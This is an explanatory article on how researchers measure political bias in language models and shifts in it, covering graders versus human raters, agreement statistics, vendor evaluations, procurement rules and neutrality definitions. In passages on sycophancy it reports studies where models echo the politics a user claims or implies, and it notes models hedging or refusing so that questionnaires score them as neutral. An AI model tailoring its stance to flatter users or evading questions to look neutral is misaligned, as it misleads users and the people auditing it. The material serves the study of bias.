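# Measuring shifts in a language model's political or stylistic bias, and why LLM graders and human raters disagree

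## What it means for a model's answers to lean, and for the lean to shift

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned from a huge body of text to write answers to requests. Its answers on political subjects can favour one side by the position they take, by what they leave out, or by helping that side more readily than the other. Researchers call this political bias, and they measure it by collecting answers and scoring them. They measure style the same way, for example to find out whether a new version of a model writes longer answers than the old one. Researchers are often interested in whether a model's answers have changed. A developer may retrain a model, or rewrite its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before each conversation), and then announce that its answers have moved closer to neutral. Anyone checking that claim needs a score for the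 answers before the change, a score for the answers after it, and a reason to trust the source of both scores.

Suppose a developer asks a model ten policy questions, on topics such as the minimum wage, the death penalty and gun ownership, then retrains the model and asks the same questions again. A scorer rates each answer from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). The scores in this example are invented.

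| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −4 | −3 | −5 | 0 | −2 | −6 | −1 | −3 | +1 | −2 | −2.5 |
| After | −2 | −1 | −3 | +1 | −2 | −3 | 0 | −2 | +1 | +1 | −1.0 |

The ten questions are the prompt set. The line from −10 to +10 is the bias axis, with left always negative and right always positive. The level is where the answers fall on that axis under one condition, here a mean of −2.5 before the change and −1.0 after it. The shift is the later level minus the earlier one, −1.0 − (−2.5) = +1.5, or 1.5 points to the right. Subtracting the means is the simplest way to compute the shift, but it doesn't show how individual answers changed. Two of the ten did not move, while the answer to question 10 crossed from one side of zero to the other. A positive shift also doesn't mean the model now leans right, since its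 answers after the change are still left of zero on average.

### Where zero lies, and why a shift can do without it

If a second scorer reads the same twenty answers and places each one exactly two points further right, the levels become −0.5 and +1.0. The shift is still +1.5, because the extra two points cancel in the subtraction. But by the first scorer's numbers, a left-leaning model moved closer to neutral, while by the second's, a nearly neutral model crossed zero and ended up twice as far from it as it began.

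Saying that a model "became less biased" requires an agreed zero point, unlike saying that it "moved to the right". The zero point is a convention, and could be the centre of a country's electorate, the midpoint between two party platforms, or an answer that partisans on both sides accept as fair. There is no reason to expect these to coincide.

Measuring a shift accurately requires a scorer that behaves the same way before and after. Suppose the retraining also made the answers more hedged, and the scorer tends to place hedged answers one point further right than their content warrants. Then one point of the measured 1.5-point shift comes from the scorer, and only half a point comes from the model's politics. The same problem arises if the developer switches to a newer grading model between the two runs or recruits a different panel of people for the second. A scorer that keeps to the middle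 of the scale causes a less serious error. If it halves every score, a true shift of +1.5 is measured as +0.75, which understates its size but preserves its direction.

### Two kinds of scorer

An LLM grader is a language model that scores another model's answers, using the question and a rubric (written scoring instructions). OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes one example. The company wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. Its model GPT-5 thinking then graded the answers for five kinds of fault, including stating a political opinion as the model's own and covering only one side of a dispute. OpenAI instructed the grader to list every problem, score each kind of fault and finish with one overall score. Graders like this make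 large tests practical. For Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded six models on 1,350 pairs of requests, with the two requests in each pair taking opposite political sides. Anthropic had previously done such tests by hand and judged that testing thousands of prompts that way would take too much labour.

A human rater is an expert, a paid crowd worker or an ordinary user who scores answers. The essay *AI's Political Architecture* reports research that its author carried out with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer. They put contentious questions to each model, asked a representative sample of Americans whether each answer was slanted and in which direction, and averaged the replies. An answer counts as neutral when the raters see no slant in it, so the zero point depends on who the raters are. Republicans saw more left-wing slant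 in every model than Democrats or independents did, although even Democrats saw some in three of the five. A panel with more Republicans would therefore have placed every model further left.

### Reliability, validity and ground truth

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent scorings agree, and validity is how well a score reflects what it is meant to measure. A grader that gave every answer a score of −3 would be perfectly reliable but useless.

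Artstein and Poesio's 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, treats reliability as a precondition for validity. If the people labelling a text are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the labelling scheme does not suit the material. The survey also warns that agreement does not prove the labels are right, because two observers "may well share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong". It was about human labellers, but the warning also applies to LLM graders, since two that learned from much the same text could well have picked up the same prejudice.

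Ground truth would settle the matter, meaning a correct score that researchers can know without relying on the graders and raters under test. Some stylistic axes have it. For example, a program can count words to place answers on an axis from terse to wordy. *AI's Political Architecture* states that no ground truth exists for contested political questions, and concludes that researchers can only compare one answer's lean with another's. Agreement between scorers is therefore the evidence most often available, so how researchers compute it matters a good deal.

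### Measuring agreement

In the example below, a grader and a human rater have each labelled the same 100 answers as leaning left or not. The counts come from a worked example by Artstein and Poesio, with political labels in place of theirs.

| | Rater: leans left | Rater: does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: leans left | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Grader: does not | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

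Percent agreement, written Aₒ for "observed", is the share of items on which the two labels match:

Aₒ = (20 + 50) / 100 = 0.70

Some of those matches would have occurred by luck. The grader put 40% of the answers on the left and the rater 30%. Had both handed out labels at random at those rates, they would have matched on "left" in 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of cases and on "not left" in 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%, which makes an expected agreement Aₑ of 0.54. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the two scorers achieved:

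κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ) = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35

Zero means chance-level agreement and one means perfect agreement. The correction for chance is largest when one label is much more common than the other. If each scorer gives the more common label to 95% of items, they would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so 90% agreement is slightly below chance.

Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, using the same rubric, agreed on 92% of individual judgements of even-handedness (equal treatment of matching requests from opposing sides). People agreed on 85% in what the company called a similar evaluation. It concluded that the models were substantially more consistent than human raters. That may be true, but the percentages alone can't establish it because they include agreement by chance. The six models' even-handedness scores average about 90%. If each grader passed 90%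 of the pairs, chance agreement would be 82%, and the graders' 92% would give a kappa of about 0.56. If the people also passed 90%, their 85% would give a kappa of only 0.17. But if they passed half of what they judged, the same 85% would give a kappa of 0.70, well above the graders' figure.

Scores on a scale such as −10 to +10 call for something other than counting exact matches. Many studies report the correlation coefficient, r. For two scorers who give an answer the scores x and y, with means x̄ and ȳ over all answers, it is

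r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Correlation runs from −1 to +1, and it is high when the answers that one scorer places further right are also the ones that the other places further right. A constant offset between the scorers does not affect it. The two scorers in the invented example are always two points apart, so their correlation is exactly 1 even though they never give an answer the same score. For this reason, Artstein and Poesio considered correlation unsuitable for measuring agreement. It is more useful as evidence about shifts than about levels, because a constant offset does not distort a shift.

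For even-handedness, Anthropic reported a correlation of r = 0.86 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as graders, and above 0.99 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. These figures compare the overall scores that the graders gave each model, not their scores for single answers. In the main results, five of the six models scored between 89% and 97%, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. With so few models, agreement that Llama 4 was much less even-handed would account for most of a high r, even if the graders disagreed about the order of the other five.

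Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between scores given to the same answer, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two scores in the whole pool, whichever answers they belong to. On a numerical scale, the disagreement between two scores is the square of their difference, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. The coefficient works for any number of scorers and allows missing scores, so it suits surveys in which each person rates only a few answers (Krippendorff, 2011, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*). For the two scorers who are always two points apart, Dₒ on the ten "before" answers is 4 and Dₑ is about 11.05, which gives an alpha of 0.64. This describes their agreement more fairly than a percent agreement of 0 or a correlation of 1, and it falls just short of 0.67, a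 threshold that researchers in computational linguistics have commonly accepted.

Alpha can be low even when observers agree on most items. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two observers agree on six items out of ten, but alpha is only 0.095 because 14 of their 20 labels fall in the same category, and chance alone would produce nearly as much agreement. Alpha also depends on how disagreements are weighted, so it is hard to interpret if that choice isn't reported. In a second example, with four observers, alpha is 0.74 if all disagreements count equally and 0.85 if they are weighted by the squared distance between labels.

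### Who uses the numbers

Developers advertise their models' results on bias tests. OpenAI announced that its GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than their predecessors'. Its scale runs from 0 to 1 and measures the amount of bias, so the drop doesn't show whether the models moved left or right. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity score above zero. Anthropic published a ranking of its own models against competitors', while conceding that there is no agreed definition of political bias or way to measure it.

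Under an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, language models that US federal agencies buy must be truthful and must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo by the director of the White House budget office, turned the order into purchasing rules. New contracts must include terms on truthfulness and neutrality, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their procedures. Agencies may ask a vendor for the results of its bias tests, and the memo gives the example of a test with pairs of prompts on political topics. The memo exempts national security systems, lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it, and sets no minimum score for models.

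The order still binds agencies, but the contract language has softened. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued a clause that became mandatory on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that most of the wording about "unbiased AI principles" had been removed. The clause also drops a ban on building in "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors now owe "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The government may still run automated tests for bias and for "unsolicited ideological content", and a contractor must give notice within seven days of any material change that materially increases the bias of a model's outputs. To meet that last duty, a contractor needs some way to measure a shift in bias. The clause is an interim measure, and formal rulemaking will follow, according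 to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

The Pentagon has kept closer to the original wording. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, described a memo of 20 October 2026 that calls compliance mandatory and supplies template contract language for both principles. A separate Pentagon directive ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days. A critic quoted in R Street's *Tech leader* called that deadline unrealistic for such a difficult problem. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, had a more basic complaint about the General Services Administration's clause. In Will (2026), *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, she supported testing models for bias but said she did not know what "unsolicited ideological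 content" meant, since people would disagree about what is ideological.

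## What counts as bias: stance, slant and unequal treatment

As McSherry objected, people disagree about what is ideological. They also disagree about what makes an answer biased. Researchers use "bias" for at least four properties of a model's answers, and a model can have one without the others. Questions about the minimum wage can illustrate all four.

Stance is the position an answer takes on an issue, such as that the minimum wage should rise. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck et al., 2025) scores stance on a five-point scale, from texts that mention only the good side of an issue to texts that mention only the bad. A model has an issue bias, in the paper's terms, if it consistently takes the same stance on an issue. The paper doesn't treat every such bias as a fault, since hardly anyone wants a model to promote racism or domestic violence. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026)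 avoids the word "bias" because it regards contested political positions as matters of ongoing debate, not distortions.

Slant is the side a reader thinks an answer favours, whether or not the answer takes a position. An answer about the minimum wage could present the arguments for both sides but open with a cleaner who can't pay the rent, and a café owner might well find it slanted. Because slant depends on the reader, researchers have to ask readers about it, as Westwood and Grimmer did in a survey of Americans.

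Detecting unequal treatment requires comparing two answers. Suppose one user asks for an essay in favour of a higher minimum wage and another asks for an essay against it. If the model writes one user a full, well-sourced essay and the other three grudging paragraphs, it has treated them unequally, even though it argued the side each user requested. Anthropic's paired prompts test for this.

A grader can point to one-sided conduct within a single answer. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a paper on answers about international conflicts, lists four kinds. A model may use loaded words for one side only, writing "collateral damage" for one army's strikes and "civilian casualties" for the other's. It may make one side's acts sound graver, give one side more or better arguments, or hold the two sides to different legal standards. Readers may perceive slant even when a grader finds none of these.

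### Four hard cases

The table shows the result for each property in four cases where the results differ. The entries follow from the definitions and are not experimental findings.

| Case | Stance | Perceived slant | Unequal treatment | One-sided conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model argues both sides equally well but votes left when forced | Left, but only when forced | Probably little | None | None |
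| A model hedges everything | None on record | Depends on the reader | None, if it hedges equally | None, unless evasion counts |
| A model echoes every user | Changes with the user | Plain to anyone who disagrees with the user | None on matching requests | Severe |
| An answer states a fact that one party dislikes | On the other party's side | Likely among that party's supporters | None | None |

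Whether an answer a model is forced to give should count as bias depends on what people use the model for. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave Meta's Llama 3.1 8B 84 sentences to finish, such as "Abortion access in America should be...". The version trained to follow instructions responded to the political ones with balanced accounts of several perspectives. Tam argues that the quiz format may produce the left lean found in many studies, because a model told to agree or disagree can't say there are arguments on both sides. This is plausible, but Tam did not also give Llama a quiz to test it. Even if Tam is right, a charity that uses the model to choose between grant applications has reason to care about its forced answers, though a student who wants to hear the arguments has little.

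A model can get a neutral stance score by hedging or by answering at random. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) argues that a questionnaire that records "as an AI, I don't hold personal opinions" will make the model look neutral, and proposes drawing out its opinions over several turns of conversation instead. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues gave eight models the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 propositions that places people on an economic and a social axis. They varied the order and labels of the options so that a model that guessed at random, or always picked the first option, would average out at the exact centre. They therefore warn against reading the near-central scores of their smallest models as evidence of moderate views.

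Models echo their users to some extent. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models on the same survey questions, changing only a sentence about who was asking. When the prompt didn't say who was asking, the models answered more like Democrats than Republicans on 70–77% of the 500 most partisan questions. That figure fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. By the study's main measure, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left, but the models started so far to the left that they had little room to go further.

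Chalkidis found nearly the reverse when OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini answered open-ended requests. On most topics it moved towards users who shared its mild lean, such as supporters of immigration or of Ukraine, and stayed near neutral or pushed back when users took the other side. The requests implied the user's politics through assumptions in their wording, whereas Törnberg and Schimmel stated a party identity outright. Neither result shows how models treat users in general. A model that agreed with every user would have a mean stance of zero over a balanced set of users, and it would pass a test of paired requests.

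In the last case, suppose an answer includes the statement that human activity is warming the climate. On an American scale that is a left-wing stance, and some conservatives will perceive slant, but few people would want a developer to train the statement away. Accuracy doesn't rule out bias, though, because a writer can mislead readers with only true statements by omitting key facts, picking convenient examples or framing them unfairly (Stray, 2025, *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*). A fair test has to consider which facts an answer includes as well as whether they are correct.

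### OpenAI's five faults and its 0 to 1 score

OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation scores how a model behaves within a single answer. Its topics come from American party platforms and from cultural disputes, such as those over gender roles and parenting. The five questions on each topic differ sharply in tone. On immigration, the charged liberal question asks why the country funds "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative question says the country is being invaded. The neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy.

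The grader looks for five faults:

- **User invalidation** is language that dismisses the user's view in political terms, beyond factual disagreement, for instance by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- **User escalation** means taking up the political stance in the prompt and amplifying it.
- **Personal political expression** means presenting a political opinion as the model's own.
- **Asymmetric coverage** means stressing one legitimate perspective, or leaving others out, when the user has not asked for a one-sided answer.
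- **Political refusal** means declining to engage with a political question without a valid reason under the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

OpenAI calls these five "axes", but none of them measures a position between left and right. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objected that the company never defines bias and that its axes target behaviours. The list of faults serves as a definition, so in the first hard case, a model that picked the left-wing policy whenever it was forced to choose could still score zero if its ordinary answers were balanced.

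The worst scores among OpenAI's older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. A 30% cut from those levels would put a GPT-5 model between about 0.07 and 0.10. OpenAI found little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. The most common faults were personal opinions, asymmetric coverage and escalation, while refusals and invalidation were rare. Charged liberal questions degraded the answers more than charged conservative ones did.

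OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. That is a percentage of all responses, including recipes and code. If 1% of responses were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

Even OpenAI's reference answers, which are its own examples of good conduct, score above zero. A perfect score of zero is therefore a stricter standard than those answers meet, and a model's score is easier to interpret when compared with theirs than with zero.

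The score measures how severe the bias is but not its direction, so it can also hide a reversal. Suppose a model had left-wing faults and scored 0.14, then had right-wing faults and scored 0.10 after retraining. The company could truthfully report that the score had fallen by almost 30%. Splitting the results by the slant of the question doesn't solve this, because a bad score on charged liberal questions could mean that the model amplified the user's politics (escalation), a fault to the left, or belittled them (invalidation), a fault to the right. OpenAI found escalation common and invalidation rare, so the pull was probably to the left, but readers have to infer that from the separate fault scores. Measuring direction requires a scale with two ends, like the 1 to 5 scale in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), which runs between a left-wing and a right-wing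 anchor response.

### From the Political Compass Test to realistic requests

Much of the early evidence that models lean left came from quizzes, above all the Political Compass Test. It offers four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann et al., 2024) reviewed research up to February 2024 and found 12 papers that had given the test to language models, ten of which used prompts designed to force a choice.

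Röttger and colleagues then stopped pressing the models to choose an answer. Even the most compliant of their ten models gave an unusable reply to about a quarter of the propositions, and several gave almost only unusable replies. In a sample of 100 unusable replies, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 argued both sides.

Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a proposition also moved its economic score from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. That change was larger than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020. On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed when it had to tick a box but mostly disagreed when it had to write something like a blog post, and the reverse never happened. Two thirds of its changes on economic questions were from left to right. Röttger and colleagues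 concluded that researchers should make "local" claims about a particular setting rather than "global" claims about a model's values.

The models in that study are now obsolete, but the test is still in use. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it as a consistent basis for comparing many models, and cites evidence that different questionnaires place models on the same side. Debevc and colleagues used the same test but averaged each model's results over 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and other settings. Most of their models still came out economically left-wing and libertarian, though instructions, language and answer format all significantly affected their positions.

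Other researchers now test models with requests that resemble ordinary use. IssueBench combines 3,916 request templates from real chat logs, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues in three framings, which makes about 2.49 million prompts. Röttger and colleagues ran a subset of the prompts on eight models. Under neutral framing, on 180 of the 212 issues, GPT-4o-mini took the same stance in at least half of its texts. On 111 of those 180, the stance was for or against the issue, so the lean doesn't depend on multiple-choice questions.

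Templates can make a model look more slanted than realistic prompts do. Chalkidis compared them with prompts that an LLM had written in imitation of real users. On neutral requests for information about climate change, GPT 5.4 mini leaned towards climate urgency by 1.63 points under the templates and 0.39 under the imitations, out of a maximum of 2. The model seems to have treated the phrase inserted into the templates, "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", as an assertion that the problem is serious. Across 18 neutral settings, the answers were on average 0.48 points from neutral under the templates and 0.07 under the imitations. Climate change and the war in Ukraine accounted for 85% of the total difference, so the problem lies mainly in how researchers phrase particular topics.

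*PoliticsBench* (2026) uses multi-turn role-play. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) uses posts by politicians from governing and opposition parties, and finds limited consistency between different ways of prompting the same models.

Length limits can also affect whether a model presents both sides. In a June 2026 analysis, the *Washington Post* told models to write no more than 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side. ChatGPT mostly presented left-leaning arguments, while Google's Gemini overwhelmingly gave both sides, according to Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026). The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments 43% of the time.

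### Swiss questionnaires and Swiss referenda

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared two ways of measuring models' political positions in Switzerland. The first used policy questions from Smartvote, a questionnaire that helps Swiss voters find candidates who share their views, and compared the answers of 66 models with those of 184 members of the lower house of parliament. In the second, nine models received the official summaries of 48 federal referenda held between 2021 and 2026 and voted yes or no on each. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time in the main version of this test, which left eight models to compare with the parties' official voting recommendations.

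For each model, Barmettler correlated parties' positions from left to right with the model's agreement with them. A negative correlation means that the model agrees less with parties further to the right. The mean for the eight models was −0.77 on Smartvote and +0.34 on the referenda, and every model's correlation was higher on the referenda. On average, the models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist Die Mitte on Smartvote, but 22 points less on the referenda. A model's position on Smartvote did not predict how it voted on the referenda.

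Some of the votes had little to do with left and right. Grok 4.20 voted yes on only 3 of 48 referenda and Mistral Large on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Barmettler interprets this as aversion to change. Mistral's votes also varied with the language of the question. Its yes votes rose from 17% in German to 82% in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers, although it refused 42% of the Romansh questions.

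The comparison covers only eight models, and its instruments differ in their questions and answer scales as well as in how concrete they are. The models may also have learned the referendum results in training. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority of Swiss voters 97.9% of the time. Memorised results could explain the move to the centre, although Barmettler argues that they could not. A model that merely recalled the results would agree most with the parties most often on the winning side, which in Switzerland tend to be centre parties. Models did no significantly worse on referenda held after their release, but there were few of these. The study is good evidence that a lean on a questionnaire need not carry over to concrete decisions, but weaker evidence that the models are centrist.

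### What neutrality could mean

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no answer can be fully neutral, because moderate views are also political positions and staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. They propose eight ways of approximating neutrality. The table lists five of these, along with the standard behind Anthropic's paired prompts and a proposal by Stray.

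| Definition | What a neutral model does | What the definition assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to answer | Silence favours nobody |
| Reasonable pluralism | Presents every reasonable view | Someone can decide which views are reasonable |
| Uniform neutrality | Responds in the same way to every user | One answer can suit everyone |
| Reflective neutrality | Mirrors each user's own leaning | Reinforcing people's views does little harm |
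| Neutrality through diversity | May lean, if other models lean differently | Users know how each model leans and can choose |
| Even-handedness | Helps opposing sides equally well | The paired requests really are equivalent |
| Maximum equal approval | Gives the answer that the largest equal share of each side finds fair | Someone can identify the sides that matter |

These definitions conflict in practice. A developer who adopted reflective neutrality would train a model towards behaviour that OpenAI's grader penalises as user escalation. Pluralism can also go too far. Fisher and colleagues wanted plain answers to questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several sides in 68.8% of cases.

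Stray proposes maximum equal approval, which treats an answer as most neutral when both sides approve of it equally and as much as possible. Stray would measure approval by asking people on each side whether an answer fairly represents their view among others. Suppose that 80% of the left and 30% of the right approve of one answer, 55% of each side approve of a second, and 20% of each side approve of a third. The second is the most neutral. Stray had first rejected two simpler ideas. One was that a model should never change anyone's mind, but a model trained to have no effect on people's votes might hide good arguments or even lie. The other was objectivity, which gives no rule for deciding which facts matter most.

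Stray calls this an empirical ground truth, but it comes from the raters' own judgements, so it can't serve as an independent check on them. Those judgements are also subject to the hostile media effect, in which partisans perceive even careful, balanced reporting as biased against them. Stray suggests that the best possible answer to a question about the war in Gaza might win only 20% approval from each side. Somebody must also decide which groups count as sides. Stray thinks a model shouldn't hedge about the shape of the earth in every answer, but should include the best arguments for a flat earth if the user believes in one.

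## Turning scores into a signed measure of change

Under any definition of neutrality, a developer will have scores or labels from before and after a change. Developers can combine these into one signed number in several ways, and the method they choose can determine whether a shift appears at all.

### Subtracting question by question

The usual method compares each answer with the answer to the same question under the other condition. For question i, with scores yᵢ before and after, the difference and the mean shift over n questions are

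dᵢ = yᵢ(after) − yᵢ(before)

Δ = (1/n) Σ dᵢ

For the ten invented policy questions whose mean score went from −2.5 to −1.0, the differences are +2, +2, +2, +1, 0, +3, +1, +1, 0 and +3, so Δ is +1.5, the same as from subtracting the means. What pairing improves is the precision. The paired standard error, roughly the amount by which Δ would vary if the developer repeated the test with other questions of the same kind, is

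SE = √[ Σ(dᵢ − Δ)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

Here the standard error is 0.34, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about +0.7 to +2.3. Treating the two columns of scores as answers to unrelated questions would give a standard error of 0.86 and an interval from −0.3 to +3.3, which includes no change. Pairing gives a narrower interval because some questions draw more left-wing answers than others both before and after, and pairing removes that variation. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) set out this approach for tests of language models.

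### When questions share a topic

The formula assumes that every question adds independent evidence, and sets of political questions rarely meet that assumption. OpenAI's 500 questions, for example, cover only 100 topics. If retraining changed how a model talks about immigration, all five immigration questions will probably move together. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this. Applied to differences, the version in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) is

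SE(clustered) = √[ SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (d_ic − Δ)(d_jc − Δ) ]

where c is a topic and i and j are two different questions on it. When questions on the same topic depart from the mean shift in the same direction, their products are positive and the standard error grows. If the five wordings of each topic moved in perfect lockstep, 500 questions would carry no more information than 100, and the true standard error would be √5, or about 2.2, times the naive one.

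The bootstrap gives much the same result by resampling. A program draws topics at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original set, keeping each topic's questions together. It recomputes Δ from that sample, repeats both steps thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the Δ values as the interval. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, resamples whole clusters this way. It also treats repeated answers to one question as a cluster, since asking a question ten times averages out some of the model's randomness but gives less information than asking ten different questions.

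*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the most thorough treatment of uncertainty, though it studies safety rather than politics. It measured whether fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) had made models less safe. Each model answered every prompt twice. Because the model is the same in both runs, the true difference is zero, so the gap between them serves as a null test. On one set of 180 prompts, the two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points, so a reported shift of 2 points on that set would be hard to tell from noise.

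Kaplan also estimates that the smallest shift a test would detect 80% of the time is about 2.8 standard errors. Halving that minimum takes four times as many questions. A developer who announces that a model's politics did not change should therefore report how large a change the test could have missed. To find this limit, Kaplan takes the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. An interval from −0.4 to +0.9, for example, supports the claim that any shift was smaller than 0.9 points in either direction.

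### Counting agreement and disagreement

Some scorers produce labels instead of points on a scale. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, collected responses from 11 models to 89 political statements, mostly in free text. They trained a classifier to label each response as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. With A, D and N as the numbers of agreeing, disagreeing and neutral responses to statements from one side, the measure is

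Bias(side) = (A − D) / (A + D + N)

Total = [Bias(right) − Bias(left)] / 2

The total runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right), and the shift is the total after a change minus the total before it. Using statements from both sides keeps a model that agrees with everything from appearing biased, because it scores +1 on each side and the two scores cancel.

Neutral responses stay in the denominator, so the total can change when a model takes sides less often, even if it favours the same side as strongly when it does. Suppose a model agrees with 30 of 50 left-wing statements, disagrees with 10 and is neutral on 10, and does the reverse for 50 right-wing statements. Its total is −0.4. After retraining, half of its non-neutral responses on each side have become neutral, so it agrees with 15 left-wing statements, disagrees with 5 and is neutral on 30. The total is now −0.2, a shift of 0.2 to the right,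 although the model still favours the left by three to one when it takes a side. With neutral responses left out of the denominator, the total would be −0.5 both times and the shift would be zero. Either version is defensible, and including neutral responses reflects the fact that a user is less likely to get a left-wing answer after retraining. But readers need to know the share of neutral responses to interpret the result.

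Faulborn and colleagues dropped unrelated responses, along with any that the classifier labelled with less than 90% confidence. The confidence filter removed about a third of the data, but a check against hand-labelled responses confirmed that it made the remaining labels much more accurate. A filter like this could still distort a measured shift. If retraining makes answers more hedged, and the classifier is less sure about hedged answers, the "before" and "after" figures will describe different selections of answers.

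### Refusals, and what item response theory adds

Refusals can make a model appear to shift when its remaining answers haven't changed. Suppose seven of the ten invented answers stay the same, but the model now refuses the three questions on which it was furthest left, with scores of −4, −5 and −6. The mean of the other seven is −1.4, an apparent shift of 1.1 points to the right. If the developer counts each refusal as a zero, the mean is −1.0 and the shift is +1.5, the same as when the model's answers did move. If the developer compares only the questions that the model answered both times, the shift is zero, and the rise in refusals from none to 30% is a separate finding. The last method is the clearest, because refusing a question and answering it more moderately are different changes.

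Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, build this separation into the statistics. They use item response theory, a family of models from educational testing that estimates a respondent's position and the properties of each question together. In the two-parameter version, the probability of a given response to question i is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−αᵢ(θ − βᵢ)))

Here θ is the respondent's position and βᵢ is the position at which the response becomes more likely than not. The discrimination αᵢ is how sharply the question separates respondents on either side of βᵢ. For example, two statements that right-wing respondents tend to agree with might both have β = 0, but the first has α = 2 and the second has α = 0.5. If a language model moves from θ = −1 to θ = 0, its chance of agreeing rises from 12% to 50% on the first statement, but only from 38% to 50% on the second.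 A plain average gives both statements equal weight, whereas item response theory gives more to the first. Item response theory can also place models that answered different questions on one scale, if each question works the same way for all of them. Retraining could break that condition, for instance by teaching a model a stock reply to one well-known question.

Wachter and colleagues applied this in two stages to 105 statements. They first estimated how strongly each language model tended to avoid taking a side, then estimated the lean of the remaining responses. The unmodified GPT-3.5 avoided taking a side in 92.55% of cases and a small unmodified Llama model in 55.02%, while versions of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to be liberal or conservative almost never avoided it. Any estimate of the unmodified GPT-3.5's lean therefore rests on about 7% of its responses. This pilot's question weights come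 from only six models, all now obsolete. Sampling each model 105 times does not make up for that, just as repeated answers don't count as new questions. The weights are not yet fit for reuse, but estimating refusal and lean separately is worth copying.

### Asking which answer is further left

An answer's score can depend on the scale used. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five LLMs rate texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 scales. The scales differed in range and in whether they included negative numbers or allowed decimals. Changing one of these features moved a text's score by about a tenth of the scale's length on average across the three tasks. It also moved 13–15% of the political texts between the categories left, centre and right. Adding a rubric made almost no difference. On a scale from −10 to +10, a tenth of the length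 is 2 points, more than the whole shift in the invented example, although changes in individual texts' scores partly cancel out in a mean. A developer should therefore use the same scale for both runs, and readers should be wary of comparing shifts from studies that used different scales.

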